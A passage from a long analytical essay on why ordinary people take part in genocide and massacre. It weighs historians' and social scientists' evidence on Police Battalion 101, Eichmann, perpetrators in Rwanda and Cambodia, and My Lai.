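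Goldhagen cited a member of Battalion 101 who testified that whenever a superior asked for men for an execution squad, enough volunteered, and that so many came forward at Józefów that some had to stay behind. Another member said that photographs of the battalion's operations hung on a wall, that anyone could order copies, and that he had ordered some himself. Goldhagen also pointed out that officers in at least nine police battalions had told their men they need not kill. He argued that if men knew they could decline and killed anyway, they must have approved of the killing.

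He offered a better test, a death march from the camp at Helmbrechts in the last weeks of the war. On the second day, one of SS leader Heinrich Himmler's adjutants ordered the guards to stop killing Jews and to treat the prisoners well. Over the next three weeks the guards killed 275 of the 580 Jewish women, or 47 percent. They killed none of the roughly 600 non-Jewish women who had set out on the same march. The guards and the orders were the same for both groups, so neither explains the difference. The Jewish women may have started the march in worse health, and years of camp practice had taught the guards to treat Jewish lives as worthless. Even so, the case is strong evidence that the victims' identity affected how the guards behaved, even when they had been ordered to treat prisoners well.

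The evidence for the wider claim about German culture is weaker. Goldhagen noted that of 28 prominent antisemitic writers who proposed solutions to the "Jewish Problem" between 1861 and 1895, 19 called for physical extermination. Because the count includes only antisemitic writers, it cannot show how many Germans agreed with them. Generalising from the killers to the nation doesn't establish the claim either. If the policemen were a fair sample of German men, other German men would probably have killed in their place, whether the motive was antisemitism or peer pressure.

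### Browning's answer

To separate shared belief from pressure, Browning looked in his reply for cases in which one was present without the other. He started with a witness who had no reason to protect the Germans.

Oswald Rufeisen, a Jew passing as a Pole, worked for eight months as an interpreter at the police post in Mir. The Germans there were middle-aged reservists who murdered Jews throughout the area. Rufeisen described the second in command as a beast in human form, but said that others were less enthusiastic. The men regarded fighting partisans as proper military work, but killing Jews seemed "dirty" to them, and they thought it better not to discuss it. This suggests that they did not all believe they were saving Germany, but it doesn't rule out antisemitism, since people can find a task disgusting and still think it has to be done.

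Battalion 101 also killed people who were not Jews. In January 1943 some of its men were on their way to the cinema when they heard that Poles had shot a German policeman. They went to the village of Niezdów, where all but the oldest inhabitants had fled. During the reprisal they learned that the policeman was only wounded, but they shot the twelve to fifteen Poles who remained, mostly women, burned down the village and went back to the cinema. Browning also cites German massacres of Greek and Italian civilians. These cases show that German units did not need a special hatred of Jews to shoot defenceless people. But a reprisal for an attack differs from a campaign to kill every member of a group, so these cases cannot show that the men would have exterminated the Poles as readily as the Jews.

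Fourteen young men from Luxembourg, which Germany had annexed, served in the battalion in Poland. They had not grown up in German culture, so on Goldhagen's theory they should have behaved differently. Browning found only one German witness who described their role in any detail, and he said they were present at every action of their company after Józefów. Two of the Luxembourgers later wrote memoirs recounting everything they had done to resist the Germans, such as passing information to the Polish underground, but neither mentioned Jews. Browning infers that they took part in the killing like most of their comrades, since they would surely have boasted of refusing. His inference is reasonable, but it concerns a very small group and rests mainly on what the memoirs omit.

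Browning's criticism of Goldhagen's method is more damaging. Goldhagen excluded any statement that tended to excuse the killer who made it, unless other evidence confirmed it. One statement he left out came from a policeman who at first told investigators he remembered only a few minor deportations. Two days later the man returned uninvited to unburden his conscience. He said he had deliberately missed his fourth victim at Józefów, run into the woods, vomited, and sat alone for two or three hours. Some stories of reluctance were certainly false, but a historian who discards nearly all of them will conclude that the killers were willing whether or not they were.

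Browning also examined what the Order Police taught its men. Training included a month of ideological education, and officers gave weekly talks. About 200 issues of the police's educational circulars contained only two articles devoted entirely to Jews, and the most thorough pamphlet on race came out in 1943, after most of the Jews in the battalion's area were dead. None of the surviving material prepared policemen to shoot women and children. This is good evidence that the police had not brainwashed the battalion. It matters less to Goldhagen's argument, which was that the men had learned their hatred long before they joined the police.

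Browning and Goldhagen disagreed less about peer pressure than they seemed to. Goldhagen objected that peers can push a man to kill only if they themselves approve of killing, but a policeman who hated the work could see everyone around him shooting and conclude that he alone had doubts. Browning accepted that years of propaganda had left the men feeling no obligation to Jews, which made it much easier to conform. In Leader Maynard's terms, ideology can influence a man through other people's expectations as well as his own convictions. The evidence supports Browning's view that motives varied, but a purely situational account would have trouble explaining the women of Helmbrechts.

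Roth defends such an account, basing it on Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people went along with a group against the evidence of their own eyes. He argues that explanations of this kind cannot be combined, since if one is true the others become irrelevant. Battalion 101 fits this view poorly, because conformity can explain why a man stayed in the firing line, while antisemitism explains why he could bear to face Jewish children there.

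### What happened to men who refused

After the war, defendants in many trials said that they would have been sent to a concentration camp or killed if they had disobeyed. Browning reports that in 45 years no defendant or defence lawyer documented a case in which someone received such a punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. Goldhagen agreed. The lack of a documented case is stronger evidence here than missing records usually are, because hundreds of defendants and their lawyers had every reason to search for one.

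Men who refused to shoot could still suffer for it. The man who first stepped forward at Józefów went on almost every operation against partisans afterwards, and suspected it was because he had stepped forward. Another who had not joined the shooters got extra guard duty and no promotion, and his officers considered him "no man". One vengeful officer put a policeman on a firing squad because he had not yet shot anybody. But Buchmann openly told Trapp that he would take no further part in operations against Jews without an explicit order. Trapp protected him, and in November 1942 the police recalled him to Hamburg, where he later won promotion.

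The regime tolerated men who quietly excused themselves, but not men who tried to persuade others to refuse. Browning notes that members of killing units who encouraged their comrades not to shoot faced courts martial for undermining morale. Most refusers stayed well within this limit by saying that they were too weak to kill. This implied that killing took strength, and it spared their comrades any moral reproach. The battalion could do without them. For Browning, the most important fact about Trapp's offer is that it made no difference, because the unit still killed the Jews it had orders to kill.

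A mistaken fear of punishment can still affect behaviour, and officers in other units may well have bullied their men into believing they had no choice. For the men of Battalion 101, that excuse is hard to accept after Trapp's speech. Even a man who did not hear the speech would soon have noticed that Buchmann and others were declining to shoot and coming to no harm.

The files contain much less about why these particular men refused. Buchmann and another policeman, Gustav Michaelson, both said that they had businesses or trades to return to and did not care about promotion. Buchmann added that he had known many Jews through his work. These are differences in circumstances as much as in character. Nobody measured the empathy or authoritarianism of the refusers and compared them with the shooters, so the evidence from the battalion cannot show which traits mattered. Even Buchmann gave way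 at least once, leading his platoon to a shooting at Łuków when Trapp was absent and the local Security Police demanded men.

### Ordinary men or committed Nazis?

The men of Battalion 101 were very unlikely killers, but they were only one unit, and Mann wanted to know whether perpetrators in general were like them. He collected the biographies of 1,581 men and women involved in Nazi genocide, the largest such sample at the time. About a tenth, including most of the women and the ethnic Germans recruited from abroad, seemed fairly ordinary. Of the rest, two-thirds were long-standing Nazis and a third had been political extremists before the war. Many had made careers of violence. Times Higher Education's *Bitter ideology united killers* (2001) reported his conclusion that ideologically motivated Germans had become inured to their crimes through escalating political violence.

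Sixty percent of Mann's sample were committed Nazis, a far higher proportion than in Browning's battalion. Part of the gap probably comes from the sources. A person had to leave a substantial record to enter Mann's sample, and prosecutors took more interest in commanders and notorious killers than in a docker who had stood in a cordon. We therefore can't use the sample to estimate what share of all perpetrators were committed Nazis.

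Committed Nazis in the killing organisations tended to have higher ranks and longer experience, which put them in a position to influence the ordinary men below them. Browning's evidence on selection fits this. The Nazi state selected its organisers but took whoever was available for the firing squads. Himmler chose senior SS and police leaders carefully, and Reinhard Heydrich's security office put considerable effort into picking officers for the Einsatzgruppen, the mobile units that shot Jews in the Soviet Union. Of about 400 people who had worked on murdering disabled Germans, the SS transferred only 96 to the death camps in Poland, and the journalist Gitta Sereny concluded that somebody must have chosen them with care.

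Ideological commitment differs from a cruel disposition, though the two may go together. John Steiner, who studied former SS volunteers, concluded that violent men had chosen to join the organisation. He believed their violent tendencies had lain dormant until the SS encouraged them, and noted that they returned to law-abiding lives after 1945. The psychologist Ervin Staub replied that such a dormant capacity is very common. Mann's biographies don't show which view is right, because a man with ten years of street fighting behind him may have joined the Nazis because he was violent, or become violent after joining.

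The sociologist Stefan Kühl, in *Ordinary Organizations* (2016), argues that it is a mistake to look for a typical motive among the killers. Organisations are useful because their members need not share a motive. A police battalion could draw on conviction, coercion, comradeship, pay and the attractions of the work, and the result for the victims was the same whichever of these moved a particular man. Kühl also stresses that the policemen killed as an official duty, backed by the authority of the state. His account explains how believers and doubters could work together so effectively, but it is less helpful in explaining why some of them did much more than the organisation required.

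Ambition may be one reason Einsatzgruppen officers killed, though historians have not agreed on how much it mattered. *Profiles of Mass Murder*, a dissertation based on postwar trial records, distinguishes several types of killer among the officers and rejects the idea that every one was a willing tool of the regime. The political scientists Christian Gläßel and Adam Scharpf have recently made a much stronger case for careerism, as DW describes in *Hitler's henchmen killed for promotions and recognition* (2026). They studied the service records of thousands of Argentine army officers and found that poor performers, who risked dismissal, were more likely to join the military dictatorship's secret police, where torture and murder gave them a chance to save their careers.

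The headline about Hitler's henchmen goes well beyond this evidence. No comparable dataset exists for Nazi Germany, so Gläßel and Scharpf rely on individual biographies there. One subject is Waldemar Klingelhöfer, an opera singer who joined the SS intelligence service and later ordered and carried out executions with an Einsatzgruppe. He is a strange example of plain career pressure, because DW itself reports that he had joined an antisemitic association in 1920 and published a book on the influence of Jews and Freemasons in Russia. Ambition may have determined how hard he worked for the SS, but he was an antisemite long before it employed him.

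### Cruelty that nobody ordered

Many perpetrators did more than their orders required, which obedience alone does not explain. They beat and humiliated people they were about to kill, volunteered for extra shootings, and took photographs as souvenirs, often after superiors had forbidden it. Goldhagen describes German soldiers who arrived in the Polish town of Łosice in 1940, before any programme of extermination existed. They behaved politely until they learned that most of the inhabitants were Jews, then began clubbing people for not tipping their hats quickly enough and made them polish their boots.

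This is the hardest evidence for an obedience theory to explain. The psychologist Leonard Berkowitz objected in 1999 that Milgram's experiments left out the sadism that was a significant feature of the Holocaust and obscured the difference between those who began the policy and those who carried it out. Mastroianni's *Obedience in Perspective* quotes Milgram's biographer, Thomas Blass, who thought Milgram could explain dutiful destructiveness but not the "zealous hate-driven cruelties" of the Holocaust. In Milgram's laboratory, only 2 of 40 people gave severe shocks when they were free to choose, so something must have made unforced cruelty much more common in occupied Poland.

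Goldhagen attributes the killers' cruelty to hatred of Jews, which explains the sudden change at Łosice very well. Browning replies that terrible cruelty has accompanied many other mass killings, including those by the Croatian Ustasha and the Khmer Rouge, whose members had not inherited German antisemitism. Cruelty therefore does not require that particular belief, but it may require a similar one, since those killers had also learned to despise their enemies.

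The historian Edward Westermann emphasises the killers' social life after work. He wrote about alcohol, masculinity and atrocity in *Beyond "Ordinary Men"* (edited by Pegelow Kaplan, Matthäus and Hornburg, 2019), and at greater length in *Drunk on Genocide* (2021). Browning had treated drinking mainly as a way to numb horror, citing a teetotal policeman who said that such a life was intolerable sober, but Westermann argues that perpetrators also drank to celebrate. In SS and police units, men proved their toughness by killing and by drinking, and they boasted about their killings while they drank. In some Lithuanian towns the shooters received schnapps rations after each killing, and commanders arranged social evenings for them.

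If Westermann is right, some of the cruelty was a performance for comrades. A man could win admiration by inventing a new humiliation that no superior had asked for. This extends the situational explanation beyond obedience, because the peer group rewards cruelty as well as compliance. But someone has to go first and others have to enjoy watching, and people differ in how readily they do either. Browning calls Lieutenant Gnade the most ruthless and sadistic killer in Battalion 101, a man who took pleasure in his work. Other officers drank and faced the same peer pressure without becoming like him.

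### How reluctant men became hardened

Gnade had not always enjoyed killing. On an earlier assignment he had hurried his men back from Minsk to keep them out of a massacre. Many of the policemen who were horrified at Józefów later volunteered casually for firing squads. Few of them had seen combat, so the war had not brutalised them beforehand. Browning concludes that their brutality was an effect of the killing rather than its cause.

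The later killings were easier for the men, partly because nothing seemed as terrible after Józefów and partly because their work changed. In most of the ghetto clearances, the auxiliaries drove people from their homes and shot those who could not walk, while many policemen stood guard. The gas chambers were out of sight. The deportations killed more people than the battalion's own shootings did. Yet decades later, men who could not hide their horror at Józefów spoke of the deportations with detachment and said they had only been in the cordon.

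Part of the apparent hardening may have come from how officers selected the men. For small shootings they asked for volunteers or picked men they knew to be willing, and they left known refusers at home. Suppose 20 men out of 100 don't mind killing, and a first massacre uses all 100 while later squads need only 20. If the willing men always volunteer, an observer will see mostly shaken men in July and only callous ones in October, although nobody has changed. Some individuals did change, including Gnade and the men who went from nausea to volunteering, but the interrogations don't show how many.

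### Eichmann

Adolf Eichmann organised the deportation of Jews from across Europe but never had to shoot anyone himself. Hannah Arendt, who reported on his trial in Jerusalem in 1961, thought he was a new kind of criminal, a shallow careerist who did not think about what he was doing, rather than a monster or a fanatic. She called this the "banality of evil". In a 1964 conversation quoted by DW, she described him as a typical bureaucrat and said, "I don't think ideology played a very large role."

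Milgram's experiments seemed to confirm Arendt's view, and the two became a standard explanation of the Holocaust. *Beyond the Banality of Evil* (2013), by the criminologist Augustine Brannigan, describes the reaction against this explanation. David Cesarani, who published a biography of Eichmann in 2004, complained that the combined influence of Arendt and Milgram had misled a generation of scholars. He described Eichmann as a fairly conventional young man rather than a monster. In his account, Eichmann joined the Nazis in Austria, learned to see Jews as an enemy while working for the SS, and came to pursue their destruction with energy and initiative.

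Bettina Stangneth found even stronger evidence of conviction in what Eichmann said and wrote in Argentina, where he hid after the war. In *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011), she used his notes and the transcripts of his long conversations in 1957 with Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist and former SS man. Eichmann told Sassen's circle that he had not merely followed orders, and that he regretted not having killed all of Europe's Jews. Stangneth argues that he played the dull official in Jerusalem to save his life.

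Eichmann had an audience in Argentina too, old Nazis to whom he had reason to exaggerate his importance and zeal. His conduct during the war is therefore better evidence than what he said there or at his trial. In July 1944 the Hungarian regent, Miklós Horthy, halted the deportation of Hungary's Jews and had a train from the camp at Kistarcsa turned back. Eichmann detained the leaders of the Jewish council in his office for a day so that they could not raise the alarm, and sent the prisoners to Auschwitz. He had general orders to deport Hungary's Jews, but a bureaucrat who cared only about obeying could have blamed Horthy and waited.

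## Surveys and interviews of perpetrators in Rwanda and Cambodia

The German files describe the killers in far more detail than the men who might have killed but did not. Research on the Rwandan genocide fills part of this gap. In 1994 large numbers of Rwandan civilians killed people from their own communities. Community courts later listed the killers, the dead and everyone else who had lived there, so researchers could compare killers with neighbours who had lived through the same weeks and had not killed, and could interview both.

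The Rwandan genocide followed the assassination of President Juvénal Habyarimana on 6 April 1994. Extremists from the Hutu majority took over the government, which was already at war with the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a mainly Tutsi rebel army. Over about 100 days, soldiers, militiamen and civilians tried to exterminate the Tutsi minority and also killed Hutu who opposed them. *Who killed in Rwanda's genocide?* (McDoom, 2013) cites estimates of 507,000 to 850,000 dead.

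### A survey of convicted killers

Guesses about the number of killers in the Rwandan genocide used to range from tens of thousands to three million. Some Rwandan officials gave the highest figure, which would have included practically every Hutu adult. *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?* (Straus, 2004) bases a better estimate on interviews with 210 prisoners.

Straus, a political scientist, visited 15 prisons in 2002. He interviewed only prisoners who had already been sentenced, because they had less to gain from lying than those awaiting trial and he could check their accounts against the court record. He also chose only prisoners who had pleaded guilty, since those who denied everything could tell him nothing about how the attacks had worked. Officials and powerful inmates often choose which prisoners a foreign visitor meets, so in most of the prisons he picked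 names at random from a list.

He expected this sample to miss the worst killers, so his results describe the rank and file. Many of the worst killers had died or were still in Congo, and an international tribunal in Tanzania was holding others. The lists contained no soldiers who had been on active duty in 1994, and the most committed killers seldom pleaded guilty.

Straus counted as a perpetrator anyone who joined an attack meant to kill or seriously injure civilians, even if they struck nobody. He asked each prisoner how many people had been in his attack and how many cellules, the smallest administrative units, they had come from. The average was 22 attackers per cellule. By his count, genocide took place in 5,852 cellules, which gives 128,744 people. But 22 was the figure for a single attack, and different people joined on different days, so he used his own judgement to raise it to between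 30 and 35, which added between 47,000 and 76,000 people. After adding 10,000 soldiers and militiamen and reducing the total to account for areas with few Tutsi, he arrived at 175,000 to 210,000 perpetrators, or 14 to 17 percent of Hutu men aged 18 to 54.

Nearly all of these people attacked in groups. The average attack involved 116 people, and only one prisoner said he had acted alone.

Rwandan perpetrators were older than most violent criminals. Shaw (2007), reviewing Straus's *The Order of Genocide* in *World Politics*, reports that Straus found most perpetrators were in their thirties, while men in their teens and twenties were under-represented. In a 2014 survey of the research, Williams reports that perpetrators resembled the rest of the population in occupation, education, religion and marital status, and even in how many Tutsi friends and relatives they had. A study that McDoom cites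 found that neither literacy nor the size of a household's landholding predicted who took part. Men who rented land or worked as labourers were more likely to participate, but so were their landlords and employers.

These comparisons support many scholars' conclusion that the killers were ordinary, but only in demographic traits such as age, occupation and schooling. Nobody had measured the killers' empathy or aggression before 1994, so the surveys can't rule out that the men who joined were already less empathetic or more aggressive than the men who did not.

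When Straus asked about motives, most of the prisoners said they had feared what other Hutu would do to them if they refused. Recruiters had approached men in person, at home, on paths and at markets. Local instigators talked more about the threat from the RPF and the president's murder. This difference is some evidence that ordinary participants and initiators had different reasons, although Straus warns that answers about motives are among those most open to distortion.

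He also studied Giti, the one commune under government control where no genocide took place. Violence had begun to escalate there too, but stalled when the RPF arrived in the commune next door. A single case can't prove much, but it suggests that people who were on the way to killing their neighbours stopped when circumstances changed.

### Killers and their neighbours

McDoom collected data on all 3,426 people who had lived in Tare, a rural area of less than six square kilometres in south-west Rwanda, and assistants mapped their homes. Over four days in April 1994, attackers killed 136 of Tare's 215 Tutsi, including every adult. Of the 853 Hutu men aged 15 or over, 188 (22 percent) were suspects and 91 (10.7 percent) had convictions. McDoom counted a man as a suspect only if he appeared on both the official list of people who stood trial and a list from prisoners who had confessed.

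Men aged 25 to 44 were the most likely to take part, and heading a household multiplied the odds at least sixfold. This doesn't fit the picture of young men with nothing to lose. Straus attributes it to organisers recruiting by household, as local officials did for compulsory labour. If each household had to send a man, its head would often have been the one to go. The age pattern is also evidence against the idea that the genocide mainly drew in people already prone to violence, who would probably have been younger.

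McDoom's main finding is that killers lived near other killers. Among people living within 100 metres of a convicted man, 6.2 percent had also been convicted, compared with 3.3 percent around everyone else. With age, sex and several other factors held constant, each additional percentage point of convicted neighbours raised a man's odds of being a convicted killer by about 4 percent. For a man with an average risk of 10.7 percent, ten more points would raise it to about 15 percent. The estimated effect for convicted men was larger within 200 metres, at 20 percent per point, and disappeared only at 300, although McDoom writes that it tapers off with distance.

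The effect of the household looks much stronger, at 21 to 25 percent for each percentage point, but it is less reliable. On average, other convicts made up only 0.56 percent of the people a convicted man lived with. In a household of five, one other convict would make up 25 percent of the people he lived with, so this average implies that only two or three of the convicted men lived with another one. McDoom's statement that participants usually shared a household with other participants is hard to reconcile with his own figures.

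He attributes the clustering to social influence, such as pressure and example from neighbours, but acknowledges that his data can't establish the cause. He points out that killers did not move to live near each other, since most Rwandans inherited their land and sons usually built near their fathers. But this also means that many neighbours were relatives. Brothers who grew up together may have similar temperaments and opinions, and either could also explain why they joined the same attack.

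Other comparisons suggest that social ties mattered. McDoom interviewed several hundred Rwandans, and LSE's *Social networks and close quarters what led ordinary Rwandans to kill* reports that killers had much larger social networks than people who stayed out of the violence. A man who knows more people is easier to recruit, but witnesses can also recognise and accuse him more easily, which may explain part of the difference. Contact with Tutsi neighbours did not detectably reduce the likelihood of taking part. Men in mixed marriages had far lower odds of taking part, but there were too few of them for a reliable estimate.

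Williams reports that in McDoom's earlier research, Hutu perpetrators were no more prejudiced against Tutsi than Hutu non-perpetrators and had felt no more threatened. People answered years later, when killers had reason to play down their hatred. Even if the answers are accurate, ideology may still have mattered. A belief that nearly everyone shares can't explain why some people killed and others didn't, but it may explain why so many were willing to. *Rwanda's Ordinary Killers* (McDoom, 2005) argues that mass participation required both a shared outlook and the backing of the state, and that individuals then joined for reasons ranging from coercion to opportunism.

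### Small bands or a mass of neighbours?

The political scientist John Mueller argued in 2000 that small bands of thugs committed most of the violence in so-called ethnic wars, including Rwanda's. If he was right, ordinary farmers did little of the killing, and research on what turned them into killers can explain only a small part of it.

In *Justice Compromised* (2011), Human Rights Watch counted just over 12,000 of Rwanda's community courts, called gacaca, and judged their legacy to be mixed. In *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda*, Nyseth Nzitatira, Edgerton and Frizzell (2023) matched the records of about 1.6 million gacaca trials to individual people to estimate how many took part. The courts found an estimated 229,000 to 234,000 people guilty of violence, and a further 618,000 to 654,000 guilty only of property crimes. Nearly 90 percent of all participants were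 men, and their median age was 34.

These figures, which come from counts of verdicts, are a little higher than Straus's, which he extrapolated from interviews. The rough agreement between the two methods is reassuring. But gacaca verdicts contain errors in both directions. McDoom notes that some suspects intimidated witnesses or won over judges, while some innocent people confessed to get a lighter sentence. Other scholars have put the number of violent participants as high as 600,000, which would be slightly under half of the Hutu men aged 18 to 54. By all these estimates, most Hutu men did not take part in the violence, but far too many did for the perpetrators to have been small bands. The economist Thorsten Rogall estimates that about 85 percent of perpetrators were civilians rather than soldiers or militiamen.

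Mueller's argument is stronger as a claim about who did most of the killing. The prisoners Straus interviewed admitted to killing an average of 0.7 people each. He gave an example that assumed 500,000 deaths and 200,000 perpetrators, of whom 180,000 were rank-and-file civilians and 20,000 were soldiers, militiamen and especially zealous killers. At 0.7 deaths each, the civilians would have killed 126,000 people, or 25 percent of the dead. The other 20,000 perpetrators would have killed the remaining 374,000, almost 19 each.

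Straus presents this as an illustration, and it depends on prisoners reporting truthfully how many people they killed. If they admitted to only half of their killings, the rank and file would have killed about 50 percent of the victims, and a tenth of the perpetrators would have killed the rest. If all perpetrators had killed equally, each would have killed 2.5 people, more than three times what the prisoners admitted. Prisoners may well have understated their killings, but probably not by that much on average, since many had been in large groups in which only a few people struck the victims. It is therefore plausible that a minority did most of the killing.

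Violence is much less concentrated in the gacaca records than in Straus's example. Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues found that 11 percent of people accounted for 25 percent of violent crimes, about 2.7 times as many crimes each as the others. In Straus's example, the most active tenth killed about 27 times as many people each as the rest. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a court may record one crime for a man who threw grenades into a crowded church and one for a man who helped club a single person. Human Rights Watch described both extremes in its 1999 investigation and concluded that no formula could convert the number of victims into a number of killers.

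A Rwandan government study attributed 38 percent of deaths to machetes, 17 percent to clubs and 15 percent to firearms, though Straus could not verify its accuracy. If these figures are roughly right, men with guns cannot have done most of the killing directly, but zealous civilians with machetes may have. Gunmen could also depend on people who killed nobody, such as those who joined crowds surrounding churches, manned roadblocks or searched fields and marshes for anyone who had escaped.

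Human Rights Watch also found that a small number of activists drove the campaign at the beginning and again at the end, when ordinary people drew back because the government was losing the war. This fits the more careful version of the theory of rare individuals.

This evidence doesn't show that the most active killers were thugs. A soldier with an assault rifle could kill more people than a farmer with a stick without being any crueller, and a zealous civilian might have been a believer, an ambitious local politician or someone who came to enjoy the violence. Straus records that some attackers also tortured and mutilated their victims, which fear of other Hutu doesn't explain. In Tare, only one person fell into the most serious category, which included organisers of the genocide and people who committed torture or sexual violence. This suggests such offenders were rare, though some of the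 worst may have escaped the courts.

### Killers who say they followed orders

*Listening to the Perpetrators of Genocide* (Caspar, 2024) describes interviews with 55 former prisoners in two Rwandan districts in 2021. Caspar, a neuroscientist who has also studied obedience using real electric shocks, analysed 49 of the interviews. She excluded five men who insisted they were innocent and one who was drunk whenever he came. Twenty-nine of the 49 interviewees said courts had convicted them of murder. Asked why they had taken part in the genocide, most said they had been following orders. They also mentioned group pressure, fear for their own lives and hateful propaganda.

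These men had reasons to give this answer even if it was not the whole truth. Following orders makes a killer sound less responsible, and it may be easier to tell a stranger about obedience than about greed or hatred. They were speaking 27 years after the genocide, by which time they had told their stories to judges, families and fellow prisoners, and may have come to believe the most acceptable version. Rwandan law reduced the sentences of people who confessed, which gave them an incentive to learn what a good confession sounded like. Caspar and Straus both left out people who claimed to be innocent, which removes outright denials but does not correct for these possible distortions in the remaining accounts.

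The answer may still be largely true, because officials did organise the killing and tell men to join in. Straus found that once violence began in an area, local Hutu leaders used their authority to mobilise able-bodied men.

Researchers can partly correct for self-serving testimony by comparing it with court files or with a second, independent list of suspects. They can also interview people from many prisons, because inmates of one prison may have agreed on a common story. Straus based his estimate on the number of people in each attack because a prisoner had little reason to lie about that as long as nobody asked him to name the others. Admissions that do the speaker no good deserve more weight, as with the German policemen. One of Caspar's interviewees described intent rather than obedience when he said he had killed three people, and would have killed those his companions left alive,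 "because that was my intention".

The best way to test whether orders were the main cause is to use evidence that doesn't come from killers. If they were, men who lived closer to local organisers should have been more likely to take part. Convicted men in Tare lived slightly closer, an average of 170 metres from the nearest organiser compared with 220 metres for other residents. But the result depended on which other factors McDoom took into account. It held when he dropped the factors that made no significant difference, but when he kept them all, it appeared only for suspects and only in one version of the analysis. He also found that violence began early even in some places where the local authorities opposed it, which suggested to him pressure from below. A review of his later book in E-International Relations quotes his conclusion that killing became nationwide only after extremists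 had captured the central government. State backing may therefore have determined how far the violence spread, even though many people joined without a direct order.

### Former Khmer Rouge in Cambodia

In Cambodia, even identifying the perpetrators is harder. The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement led by Pol Pot, ruled from 1975 to 1979, and about a quarter of the population died. The regime split up families and gave nearly everyone a job in a work unit, a prison or the army. Caspar learned that even the medical units included untrained teenagers, some of whom had cut open living people.

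When Caspar went to Cambodia in January 2023, almost everyone she wanted to interview as a former member of the Khmer Rouge claimed to be a victim. They were partly right, since former members reported about as many traumatic experiences under the regime as people whom local staff classed as victims. Staff at the research centres also repeatedly told her that individual former cadres had only followed orders. By her count, the tribunal that tried the regime's leaders had condemned only five people in sixteen years.

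People other than the accused also offer this excuse. That may seem to support it, but it also means that former cadres can repeat an explanation their society has already accepted, without thinking much about their own motives. Rwandan killers who said the same thing had at least answered to a court.

Williams interviewed former cadres about why they took part and found no single reason. The people he portrays in *The Complexity of Evil* include a coerced killer, a fearful volunteer, an interrogator who hunted for networks of enemies, and a child guard whom the regime later turned on. He focuses on low-level participants and leaves out the leaders who designed the policy.

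From these interviews and research on other genocides, he built a model that sorts the causes of participation by their role. Motivations make a person take part. They may come from the person's own group, feelings about the victims, or self-interest, and any one of them can be enough. Facilitating factors make it easier for someone who already has a motivation to take part, but without a motivation they would never lead a person to kill. The context is the wider political situation, such as a war or revolution, without which the genocide would not happen.

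A village guard might beat a prisoner because his commander threatens him. The threat is his motivation. If he has learned to think of prisoners as vermin, that makes the beating easier, and the revolution is why the prison exists. A guard in the next village might have the same commander and the same contempt for prisoners, but beat them because he wants their watches. Under this model, looking for one typical killer is a mistake because people can commit the same violence for different reasons.

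The weakness of Williams's model is that it can fit almost any perpetrator. An earlier version, from 2014, listed nine possible motives, including obedience, peer pressure, fear, ideology, self-interest and sadism, so a researcher can nearly always find one that applies. Williams wrote then that the model still needed empirical testing, and that explaining participation required comparing perpetrators with people who did not participate. The Cambodian interviews can show that motives varied, but not how common each motive was or which people would have refused.

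### People who refused, rescued or did both

McDoom's data from Tare include 665 Hutu men whom he did not count as suspects. They did not necessarily all refuse to take part. Some may have been ill, away from home or too old to be useful, and others may have manned roadblocks or looted without joining an attack. Williams similarly argues that one of two equally frightened men may become a killer because a group comes to his door, while the other does not because nobody asks him. Low participation is therefore weak evidence that many people resisted on moral grounds.

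Refusing could also be dangerous. Straus notes that attackers killed some Hutu for declining to take part. This makes the Rwandans' claims of coercion more credible than those of Battalion 101's policemen, who could decline without facing death. But some of the men who joined may not have faced this danger, and the figures from Tare suggest that a man could often stay out of the attacks and survive.

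Some Rwandans hid Tutsi or helped them escape, and the same person could both rescue and kill. *The Complexity of Evil* and *Studying Perpetrators* (2017) both emphasise that someone who kills may at other times rescue people, stand by or become a victim. *Studying Perpetrators* adds that writers on Rwanda usually reserve the word "perpetrator" for those who attacked Tutsi and their allies, although RPF soldiers also killed civilians. An early investigation estimated that the RPF killed 25,000 to 45,000 people between April and August 1994.

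People who both killed and rescued are hard to explain by hatred alone. Suppose a man joins an attack on a church in the morning and hides his sister's Tutsi husband at night. Either he doesn't believe that every Tutsi has to die, or he doesn't act on that belief at home. Indifference to suffering doesn't explain the rescue well either, unless he expects a reward. He may have joined the attack because thirty neighbours were going and would have noticed his absence, while nobody was watching when he let his brother-in-law in.

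## Inquiries into massacre and torture by soldiers and police

Soldiers and police officers belong to units with known members, commanders and orders, so investigators can often compare units that faced the same enemy under the same rules. If fear, exhaustion and a hidden enemy were enough to cause atrocities, most units in a war would commit them at similar rates. Official inquiries are the main source for such comparisons, and they can usually compel witnesses to appear. However, they are meant to assign responsibility rather than explain behaviour, and an army that investigates itself has some reason to blame a few individuals rather than the institution.

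### My Lai

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers in Son My, a South Vietnamese village that included the hamlet of My Lai. According to the Library of Congress' *Peers Inquiry*, the army asked Lieutenant General William Peers in November 1969 to examine its original investigations of the killings. He also reconstructed the massacre itself.

In findings reproduced on the website Famous Trials, Peers concluded that the massacre resulted primarily from the orders. Lieutenant Colonel Frank Barker, who led a task force of three companies, expected to fight an enemy battalion in Son My. His staff told the company commanders that most civilians would have left for market by seven in the morning. Barker ordered houses burned and livestock killed, and gave no instructions about protecting any civilians who stayed. Captain Ernest Medina, the commander of Charlie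 Company, embellished these orders and added an appeal to revenge. Witnesses disagreed about whether he told his men to kill women and children. One squad leader quoted in The Nation remembered an order to destroy My Lai "and everything in it".

Such orders help explain why the men came in shooting, but they are a weaker explanation for why the men carried on after finding old men, women and children and meeting no resistance.

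Charlie Company's three platoons behaved differently, according to the inquiry's summary on Famous Trials. The 1st Platoon, under Lieutenant William Calley, gathered and shot one group of 70 to 80 villagers and another of 20 to 50. The 2nd Platoon killed at least 60 to 70 people and committed several rapes. The 3rd, which followed to burn the houses, killed a group of 7 to 12 women and children. The 2nd Platoon received an order to stop at about 9.20 and promptly complied, but the 1st went on killing until perhaps 10.30. Calley's leadership is an obvious explanation for this difference, though his platoon may not have received the first order.

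In another hamlet, a platoon from Bravo Company killed as many as 90 people. Peers believed only ten men took a direct part. Another platoon in the company had one man killed and seven wounded by mines or booby traps during the operation, but Peers did not attribute a massacre to it, so anger over recent losses is a poor explanation for which platoon committed one.

Many men in both companies committed no crimes. At Calley's court martial, James Dursi and Robert Maples testified that they had refused his orders to shoot villagers at a ditch. The court convicted Calley of murdering at least 22 people, and he was the only soldier convicted over the massacre.

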